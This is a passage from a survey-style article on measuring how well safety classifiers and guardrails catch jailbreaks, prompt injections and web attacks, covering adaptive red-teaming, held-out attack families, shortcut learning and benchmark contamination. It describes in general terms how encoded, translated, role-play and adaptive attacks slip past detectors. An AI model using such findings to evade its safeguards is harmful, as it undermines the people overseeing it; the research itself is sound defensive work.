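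Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, combined fast updates with a way to find the examples automatically. They worked with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company that was introducing a customer-service chatbot. In their preliminary test, a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters detected 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in base64.

AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2, a much smaller model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures how unusual each prompt is. The model represents a prompt x as a list of numbers, f(x), and AdaptiveGuard calculates its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

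d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary and correlate within the classes. Dividing by this variation makes a difference count more when the feature usually varies little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as new and updates itself. The update changes only a small number of added weights, not the original model, which helps preserve what the model learned earlier.

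Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 harmful requests using ten attack methods, including role-play, ciphers and translation into Zulu. AdaptiveGuard recognised 992 of them as new. For each method, they kept 50 of the recognised prompts for testing and supplied the rest one at a time as updates. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Base64 and Zulu needed the most updates, up to 38. When a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten methods in sequence, it detected every test attack, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

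Those results probably make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The 58 attacks that AdaptiveGuard failed to recognise as new were left out of the updates and the recovery test, although in practice they would be the hardest to recover from. The updates also contained only attacks, while the reported precision implies that AdaptiveGuard marked about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts as new. In real traffic, where attacks are rare, ordinary prompts could easily outnumber attacks among the updates, and someone would have to label them.

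The test also did not include harmless prompts in Zulu or base64. A classifier that blocked everything in Zulu would have scored 100% on the Zulu attacks, and the ordinary English prompts would not have revealed the problem. A fair test of recovery has to measure false alarms on harmless prompts that share the new attack's form, before and after the update.

### Attacks that nobody reports

A classifier can recover only if someone notices the attack. People who receive spam want it to stop and can report it. When a jailbreak works, the person who sees the answer is usually the attacker, who has good reason not to report it. Even with spam, the area above the curve for one person's email was more than 13 times as large in 2007 once feedback stopped.

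Piet and colleagues reply that a missed jailbreak is unlikely to stay hidden if many people use it. Their monitor may miss the first use because the request was mild or the moderation tool made a mistake, but a later user will probably ask for something plainly harmful and trigger the monitor. Companies can add statistical alarms for unusual traffic, as AdaptiveGuard does, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. With a bounty, a researcher may supply the first example before anyone has used the method to cause harm.

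This is a good answer for jailbreaks that spread through forums. Piet and colleagues studied that kind and excluded jailbreaks written for a single purpose. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon may need only a few answers and has no reason to share the method, so a monitor may have no later uses to catch. *Rapid Response* itself lists real-time jailbreak detection among the problems that need more research.

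The right measure therefore depends on the harm. In the two-classifier example, B misses about 12 suffix attacks over ten weeks and A misses 40, so B is better against attackers who want to produce spam or insults. But the first suffix attack has a 70% chance of getting past B and a 40% chance of getting past A. If a single success could be catastrophic, a company should prefer A, or improve B's detection of unfamiliar attacks before relying on its updates.

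## The view that only an adapting attacker is a real test

A company that cannot tolerate even one successful attack has reason to distrust all the scores discussed so far. A fixed test set, whether or not it holds out whole families, measures average performance on attacks that somebody has already written. Real attackers try one approach after another, see which ones the classifier blocks, and stay with whatever works. On the strictest of the five views, a result counts only if the attacker in the test could adapt in this way.

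### Average and worst case

Suppose a classifier detects 99% of 10,000 test attacks, and the 100 it misses all rely on the same trick. An attacker who finds that trick faces a detection rate of zero. If d(a) is the chance that the classifier detects attack a, a test set of n attacks estimates

average = (1/n) × Σ d(aᵢ)

while a company facing a determined attacker needs to know

worst case = min d(a), over every attack a that the attacker could find.

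Holding out a family only changes which attacks go into the average. The developer can report the lowest family score instead of the mean, but that is still the worst result within one collection of attacks, and attackers can look outside it. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time.

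Developers often announce scores on attacks they have already seen. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had prompted US export controls, so blocking it was worthwhile, but the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block whatever attackers tried next.

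In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. The researchers assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, not how much work it takes.

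*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. For each of several defences against prompt injection, the researchers compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the adaptive attacks' average was 11.5 percentage points higher. Some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks allowed adaptive ones to succeed up to 50.0% of the time. One of these was PIGuard, the detector that caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections in Liu's test.

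Tehabsim and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attackers and used only published jailbreaks, to find out whether detectors already have gaps before anyone adapts to them. If a classifier fails such a test, the developer can learn that it is weak without a red team. The Gemini probe, for example, missed 42.46% of narrative rewrites even though nobody had tuned the stories to evade it.

A pass is harder to interpret, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence it provides. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 test prompts or 1 in 2,000. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, which is barely any evidence. Halving the odds would take nearly 1,400 prompts, but only 138 if the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200.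 A fixed test can therefore provide good evidence about common failures, but it would have to be impractically large to do so for very rare ones.

### Anthropic's red-teaming campaigns

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from tests in which attackers were free to adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained on synthetic examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They were meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field, because a non-expert would need many correct answers to build a weapon.

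The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 were active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could learn which answers had passed and then try once more.

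None of the 113 reports that participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no participant succeeded on more than six questions across all their reports combined. Many of the better scores came from weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable. Red-team results, like detection rates, should be reported with a false-positive rate.

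Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, which used methods absent from the programs that had varied the training data. The model refused more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. The classifiers increased refusals of production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. No single method in the automated tests got answers to all ten target questions.

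Anthropic's post on the classifiers (2025) describes a week-long public contest in February 2025 to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The holdout test results had not indicated that a few hundred volunteers could find one.

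Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, but a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in practice it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the system.

Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that could get past this design, so Cunningham and colleagues built a successor and ran similar campaigns against four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of eight questions. The last column of the table gives compute use relative to the earlier design.

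| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

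Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It clearly reduces computing and refusals, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. At the rebuilt design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each query had the same independent chance of success, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in the model attacked, the size of the top reward and some of the questions.

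Results also depend on who attacks. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that made the two-classifier system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Kaur's calculation also applies to campaigns like these. Suppose a red team would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. In the 1-in-1,000 example, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds that much. But if the team would break either system 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence. The participants who attacked Anthropic's rebuilt earlier design found four universal jailbreaks, so people in such a programme can break a weaker system. Nobody knows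 how often they would break a system that a skilled weapons-builder could also break.

### Altered attacks and new families

If an adaptive test could replace a family holdout, classifiers that withstand adaptive attacks should also catch new families. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested this on network intrusion detectors. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and to use held-out families only as a check. The detectors caught nearly all the altered attacks but missed most attacks from some held-out families, so Zaro made this mismatch the subject of the study.

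The data came from CIC-IDS2017, which contains network traffic captured over five days. Each record, or flow, summarises one connection in numbers such as packet sizes and timings. Other researchers had found labelling errors in the original dataset, so Zaro used a corrected release. Removing duplicates left 1.7 million flows. The four detectors were two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost, and two neural networks, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer. Zaro set each threshold for an FPR of 1% and ran everything with five random seeds, which determine the sampled data and each model's starting point.

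For the adaptive test, several programs altered known attacks to evade the detectors. They could change only the features an attacker controls, which were 42 of the 82, and the largest permitted change roughly doubled a typical feature's value. Some programs could query the detector's score after each change. The second row of the table gives the lowest detection rate any program achieved. For the holdout test, Zaro retrained the detectors, leaving out a different one of six attack families each time.

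| Detection rate at 1% FPR | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, altered to evade | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| **Held-out families, average** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** |
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
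| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnets | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Random forest and XGBoost tied on altered attacks, but XGBoost caught only about half as many attacks from new families. Zaro's explanation is that an altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family may look entirely different. All four detectors caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which produce similar traffic.

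The tree-based detectors' high scores cannot be explained by a weak attacker. For at least 99.8% of the sampled flows, Zaro's exact search showed that no permitted change would evade these detectors. The gap between the two tests also appeared in a second dataset, where random forest detected 99.8% of altered attacks but 83.3% of held-out ones, and the 1D-CNN detected 96.3% of altered attacks but 28.5% of held-out ones.

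The limits on the attacker matter more, because Zaro's programs could only modify known attacks by a bounded amount, whereas a human red-teamer can abandon a method and invent another. The study is good evidence that a narrow adaptive test cannot replace a family holdout, but it doesn't show whether an unrestricted adaptive test could. Prompts also give an attacker far more freedom than network flows, which must still work as network traffic after being modified.

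The holdout can't replace the adaptive test either. When Zaro allowed changes of about fivefold in a typical feature, one program cut the 1D-CNN's detection rate to 18.7% and the FT-Transformer's to 66.7%, while both tree-based detectors stayed above 99%. The two networks had almost the same average on held-out families, so a developer who saw only that average would not have known that the 1D-CNN was much easier to evade. Fomin also says that a LODO score does not measure adversarial robustness.

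Some of the holdout results varied greatly with the random seed. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of botnet attacks with one seed and none with the other four. The botnet family had only 221 test flows, but results also varied for port scans, which had 2,309. Random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. A developer who ran leave-one-family-out only once could have reported a high or a low detection rate in good faith.

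Zaro tested two anomaly detectors, which might seem better suited to unfamiliar attacks because they learn only what benign traffic looks like. They caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average, despite AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. Benign traffic includes so many odd but harmless connections that most attacks did not stand out at an FPR of 1%.

### Cost and repeatability

Defenders of holdout tests can point out that few developers could afford to gather evidence the way Anthropic did. It paid participants $95,000 in the first campaign and another $55,000 in the public contest. Zaro's main experiment, with all five seeds and both kinds of test, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor. Large guardrail models take much longer to retrain, but a developer can still repeat a holdout test after every update, using the same attacks and threshold rule. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that human testing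 is expensive and that testers differ in skill.

Red-teaming results also depend on details that reports often omit. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacking model, for 22,500 simulated attacks on five targets. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Success rates were also higher with very broad or very specific instructions than with those in between. The attacker was a language model, so the effect on human testers may be larger or smaller.

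Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different quantities. One team may count a success if any of 50 attempts works, while another allows a single attempt. An attack with an independent 5% chance of working on each attempt would score 92% under the first rule and 5% under the second.

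The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says red teams can design inputs that expose a particular system's worst behaviour, but that finding no problem doesn't mean the risk is low. Testers begin with the methods they know, so a team of jailbreak enthusiasts may never try what a chemist would. A red-team campaign that finds no problems can therefore miss the same attacks as the fixed test set if both draw on the same published attacks.

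These are good reasons to run holdout tests often, but a holdout score still doesn't estimate the worst case. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming as well. They also used output from their red-teaming campaigns to build a fixed test that was easy to rerun for comparing probe designs. It contained about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never entered the training data, so it in effect held out attackers instead of attack families.

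## Do classifiers miss the attack or learn the dataset?

A low score on held-out data can have several causes. The classifier may never have learned to recognise the attack method. It may have relied on a shortcut, such as phrasing common to the harmful prompts in its training data, that the held-out attacks lack. Or the score may look low because benchmark contamination, the leaking of test examples or close copies of them into the training data, inflated the ordinary score it is compared with. More examples of the missing method should fix the first problem, but a classifier that relies on phrasing needs harmless training prompts with the same phrasing, and contamination requires a new test. Fomin's dataset classifier showed that shortcuts are available, and other experiments test whether safety classifiers use them.

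### Probes that learned the form of a request

Some of the most direct evidence for shortcuts comes from *False Sense of Security* (2025), by Wang, Wei and colleagues (a different team from the one that surveyed guardrails). They trained probes on the last layer's activations at the prompt's final token, using seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones, and accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two sets.

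They then trained probes with Alpaca as the harmless set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The paper summarises the falls in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but they varied widely by dataset. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B was 99.4% accurate on its own datasets but detected none of the HarmBench requests.

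A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. A probe that ranked prompts usefully would flag a larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones at any threshold. But in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

Grammar may explain more. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands, such as a request for three tips on staying healthy. A probe trained on those two sets could do very well by treating questions as harmful and commands as harmless, but it would then miss AdvBench's harmful requests, which are also commands. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their next experiments are consistent with it.

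They first trained naive Bayes classifiers using only which words, or sequences of two or three words, each prompt contained. These were 84% to 100% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, and most were above 95%. A probe's high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that it has learned more than vocabulary. But two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what the probe uses.

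The next experiment changed the content of the harmful requests but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts with harmless ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests, so they can flag a request without harmful content. Content had some effect, since the probes had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original versions.

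GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form as well. The probes correctly labelled 82.7% to 100% of the resulting AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, up from 21% to 37% before the paraphrase. So the probes weren't flagging all text from an unfamiliar source. The form of the requests seems to have triggered the probes, although awkward wording is another possible cause. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for replacements that sounded like the original words, giving "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. If GPT-4o produced similarly odd phrases, the paraphrase would probably have fixed them.

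The design does not test a fourth combination, harmful requests in paraphrased form. If the probes caught those, they would have learned to recognise harm as well as form. The probes' results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest they would miss many.

The last test used the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, including ones asking how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also respond to trigger words. That is plausible, but most XSTest prompts are questions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would make the same mistakes.

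Several technical choices made little difference. Detection of AdvBench stayed between 23% and 46% whether the probe read the first, middle or last layer of the three models tested. A small neural network did no better than a linear probe on the harmless versions, and models without safety training gave similar results to models with it.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench and on nearly all of Alpaca and Dolly. This is good evidence that the probes failed because of what they had learned from their training data, rather than because the attacks were too unfamiliar for the language models. The evidence would be stronger if the datasets weren't public, since the models may have been trained on them, and if the comparison had included the harder XSTest prompts.

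### Training on matched wording

In these experiments, form predicted the label throughout training, so training did not discourage the probes from relying on form. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, where 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, a prompt about how to kill a Python process has a counterpart about how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping counterparts together, and held out one group at a time.

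Across four language models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which counted short character sequences, reached 0.728. The wording was matched, so the probes had evidently learned something that the text classifier couldn't.

The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Matching the wording seems to have reduced, but not eliminated, the probes' reliance on how harmful a prompt sounds. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, which came from the benchmark's own moderation process.

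A detection rate can also be low on unfamiliar data because the threshold doesn't suit that data. In Tsatsos's results, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower overall. The probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones more often than not, so a tester who looked only at the detection rate could mistake a threshold problem for a complete failure to recognise the attacks.

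In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to the end of every prompt, telling the model to classify that prompt, and left the probe's training data otherwise unchanged. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then held out one dataset at a time. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, over nine datasets that contain attacks.

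| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |

Meaningless labels helped about as much as meaningful ones, so the gain can't come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. David and Fomin present this as a partial answer to Wang and colleagues, but it doesn't answer much of the criticism. The same instruction follows every prompt, so its words could never have distinguished attacks from benign text, and the probe may still rely on trigger words in the prompts themselves. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness. Their result fits the finding that models can recognise harmful requests when asked. Asking for a judgement may bring some of that information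 to where a probe can use it.

### Moving attacks into real web requests

A jailbreak is hard to separate from its source because its wording is often the attack. Web attacks are easier to study because a tester can move the malicious string, or payload, from one request to another. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, November 2026) did this to test detectors that screen every request to a website and send suspicious ones to a slower reviewer.

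Their payloads came from a public collection of seven attack families. One is path traversal, which uses sequences such as "../" to reach files outside the folder a website is supposed to serve. Another is Log4Shell, which exploits a flaw in widely used logging software. The collection's own test program sends each payload in the same otherwise empty request.

To check whether that mattered, Kisielewicz and colleagues trained a classifier they call a format control on the address, request type and parameter names, without the payload. It separated the attacks from recorded browsing traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. A detector trained on these requests could have scored perfectly without learning anything about attacks. Holding out a family wouldn't have exposed the problem, because all seven families used the same template.

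The researchers then put each payload into a real browsing request, where it replaced the value of one parameter. The format control's AUROC fell to 0.496, about the same as guessing. They held out one attack family at a time from training and from every later adjustment, and set thresholds to flag 5% of benign requests.

Traversal attacks still caused serious problems for the detectors. The table shows how often three detectors flagged the same traversal requests after training with and without traversal attacks. ModernBERT and Laya are small language models fine-tuned for the task, and the third detector counts short sequences of characters.

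| Detector | Traversal in training | Traversal held out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The test requests were identical, so neither unusual formatting nor harder examples can explain the difference. The detectors could learn to recognise these attacks, but did not learn to from the other six families. This is the clearest case in which leaving a family out of training caused the drop.

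ModernBERT often made mistakes with high confidence. Kisielewicz and colleagues converted its scores into probabilities that a request was an attack, assuming equal numbers of attacks and benign requests. Across ten training runs on the same data, 37% to 60% of held-out traversal attacks scored below 0.05. In the three main runs, the plainest attacks scored below 0.05 most often, at 76%. No benign training value contained "../", so a classifier may not flag a sequence that is absent from benign traffic if its training attacks didn't contain it either.

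### Shortcuts that raise a held-out score

A shortcut shared by several families can also make a held-out score too high. The payloads in this collection kept an unusual encoding of punctuation. An encoded opening parenthesis appeared in 67% to 100% of the payloads in four families, but in 0.2% of benign test requests and no traversal payloads.

The detector that counts character sequences relied on such encoding. With each family held out in turn, it caught 88% of cross-site scripting attacks (which insert a script into a web page) and 86% of attacks that tried to run commands on the server. When Kisielewicz and colleagues decoded all the requests and retrained the detector, those rates fell to 15% and 14%. ModernBERT's results on both families barely changed, and it still put the probability of an attack below 0.05 for 61.6% of traversal attacks. So the encoding explains most of the simpler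 detector's success on held-out families but not ModernBERT's failure on traversal.

An older dataset, from a 2007 contest, has the same weakness. In four of the six held-out families, 70% to 99% of attacks contain a run of at least three encoded spaces, compared with 0.1% of benign requests. The character-sequence detector had AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00 on held-out families. A developer could easily have taken these scores as proof that the detector generalised well.

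A holdout gap also depends on the benign examples that the classifier must tell apart from the attacks. When the benign data was traffic from a simulated online shop, the character-sequence detector caught 48% of the same held-out traversal payloads instead of 3%, and ModernBERT caught 83% in a single run.

### Models that were not trained for the task

Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on the attack data. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and Clef, from Cloudflare, answer a written question with a probability. Here the question was whether a request tries to attack the website. When allowed to flag 5% of benign requests, both models caught at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. When the limit was 0.1%, Jev caught 82% to 97% of each family and Clef caught 68% to 91%. But three small open models of the same type, also not trained on the attack data,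 caught at most 23% of any family at the 5% limit.

These shouldn't be treated as results on unseen attacks, because the payloads are public and neither company fully documents its training data. Holding a family out of the study's training data has no effect on a model that wasn't trained on it, so Jev and Clef may have learned about path traversal before the test.

Recent attacks provide a partial check. Jev flagged all nine of the study's exploits for vulnerabilities published after its release, and Clef flagged four of the five for vulnerabilities published after its own release. But nine out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 66%, and all nine exploits belong to known types of attack. A model trained before Log4Shell became public didn't provide a useful comparison, because it rated two ordinary types of attack as less suspicious than benign traffic.

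A set of hand-written rules is easier to date. The June 2021 version of one widely used set came out six months before Log4Shell was disclosed. It blocked every Log4Shell payload placed in a parameter, along with 2.4% of benign requests, because an existing rule for shell commands matched the same pattern of symbols. It blocked only 2% of the payloads placed in request headers, which that rule didn't check. An old detector can therefore catch a new attack if the attack contains a pattern it already recognises, in a part of the input it checks.

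### Benign twins

A larger test used exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. Kisielewicz and colleagues generated the exploits from the templates of a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks websites for known flaws. Jev caught 98% and Clef 97%. But scanner requests have unusual addresses and random strings, so a model might flag them because of those features rather than the attack.

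The researchers therefore made benign twins of 62 exploit requests by replacing the malicious value with an ordinary one, such as a search term or a file name, and leaving the rest unchanged. Jev flagged 37% of the twins and Clef 27%, far above the 5% limit for benign traffic. Jev still scored every exploit higher than its twin, so its scores also reflected the malicious values. Its threshold, set on normal browsing, was too low for requests of this unusual shape.

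Adding older exploits to the training data made the same problem much worse. With exploits from 2015 to 2024 in training, the character-sequence detector caught 94% of recent exploits, up from 34%, but it also flagged 52% of the benign twins, up from none. ModernBERT caught 99% of the exploits and flagged 89% of the twins. The format control, which received no parameter values, caught 93% of the exploits and flagged every twin.

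Every exploit in this training set was older than those in the test set, so the experiment met the main requirement of a date split. The shortcut still worked because the same scanner templates had produced both sets. Without the twins, a developer would have seen an improvement of 60 percentage points and probably concluded that training on older exploits had helped the detector recognise newer ones.

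### Public prompts and new ones

Contamination is harder to establish because few companies publish their guardrails' training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

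Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on public benchmarks or overfitted to them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. Chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, since the margin of error for the new prompts is only about 8 points.

The mix of prompts explains some of the other drops in accuracy. About 500 of the public prompts were benign, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that flags almost nothing gets many public prompts right and nearly all the new ones wrong. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But Young also reports each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmful and benign prompts separately, which makes it possible to estimate detection rates. Llama Guard detected 21% to 22% of the public harmful prompts and 19% to 27% of the new ones, so its detection rate may not have fallen at all. Qwen3Guard's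 did fall, from about 90% on the public harmful prompts to between 29% and 36% on the new ones.

The new prompts were also deliberately harder. Many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful, while Young's often use the language of business or research. In one, someone posing as a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. No guardrail caught more than 25% of these business prompts. Disguise also made a difference among the public prompts, which evidently aren't easy to detect just because they've been published. Averaged over all the guardrails, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet but no more than 28% on any category of JailbreakBench, which consists of plain requests.

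Some of the labels are also questionable. Young's examples of attacks include a customer's request for a late refund because of a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. A guardrail arguably should let these through. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but their agreement doesn't show that a safety classifier should block such requests.

Qwen3Guard is still the best candidate for overfitting. Most of the public harmful prompts were jailbreaks, so it must have learned to recognise jailbreak styles well, either from these exact prompts or from similar ones. Young's comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as in age.

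*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall and attributes it to memorisation. ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI v2 is designed to detect prompt injections, and JailbreakBench contains none. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI v2 also caught none of the plain harmful requests.

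Testers can check for memorisation directly. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes giving a language model the beginning of a benchmark example and counting the example as memorised if the model's continuation is similar enough to the real ending. This works only for models that generate free text, and it can miss an example that the model learned in paraphrase. When the training data is public, a search for overlap like Liu's is better. But even proven overlap may not explain a high score, since PIGuard did no better on attacks whose exact words it had trained on when those words appeared in a different setting.

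### Separating the causes

A developer who finds a holdout gap can first score the same attacks with a classifier that trained on the family, as in the path traversal comparison. If that classifier also misses them, the examples are hard or the labels are wrong. If it catches them, the family's absence from training caused the gap. The developer still doesn't know whether the second classifier learned to recognize the attack or only superficial features of that family's examples.

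Testing a classifier on benign twins can show which it is. The twin of a role-play jailbreak would keep the character and the story but ask for something harmless, such as a recipe. A classifier that flags both the jailbreak and its twin has learned the framing. Some companies might accept that for a template used only in attacks, but not for role-play in general, which many people do for fun.

A format control is harder to build for prompts than for web requests, because removing the attack may leave almost nothing. For prompt injection, the developer can give the control just the email or web page around the attack. For other families, a classifier based on word counts is a reasonable substitute if the developer tests it on the same held-out data as the safety classifier.

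To isolate contamination, the developer needs new requests written in the style of the public prompts. A lower score on these would suggest that the classifier had memorised the public examples. A second set, with the public requests rewritten in a new style, would measure the effect of framing. Young's 145 prompts change both the requests and the style.

On the evidence so far, classifiers learn their datasets and also miss attacks because they weren't trained on them. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained relied heavily on the form of the request, and Tsatsos's results suggest that better-matched training data helps. ModernBERT still failed on path traversal after the researchers removed the template and the encoding, so better formatting would not have fixed it. The evidence for contamination is the weakest of the three, because the largest reported drops in performance have other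 plausible explanations. None of these studies applies all the controls to jailbreaks, so nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes to a guardrail's typical holdout gap.

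## Do average scores hide families that are missed?

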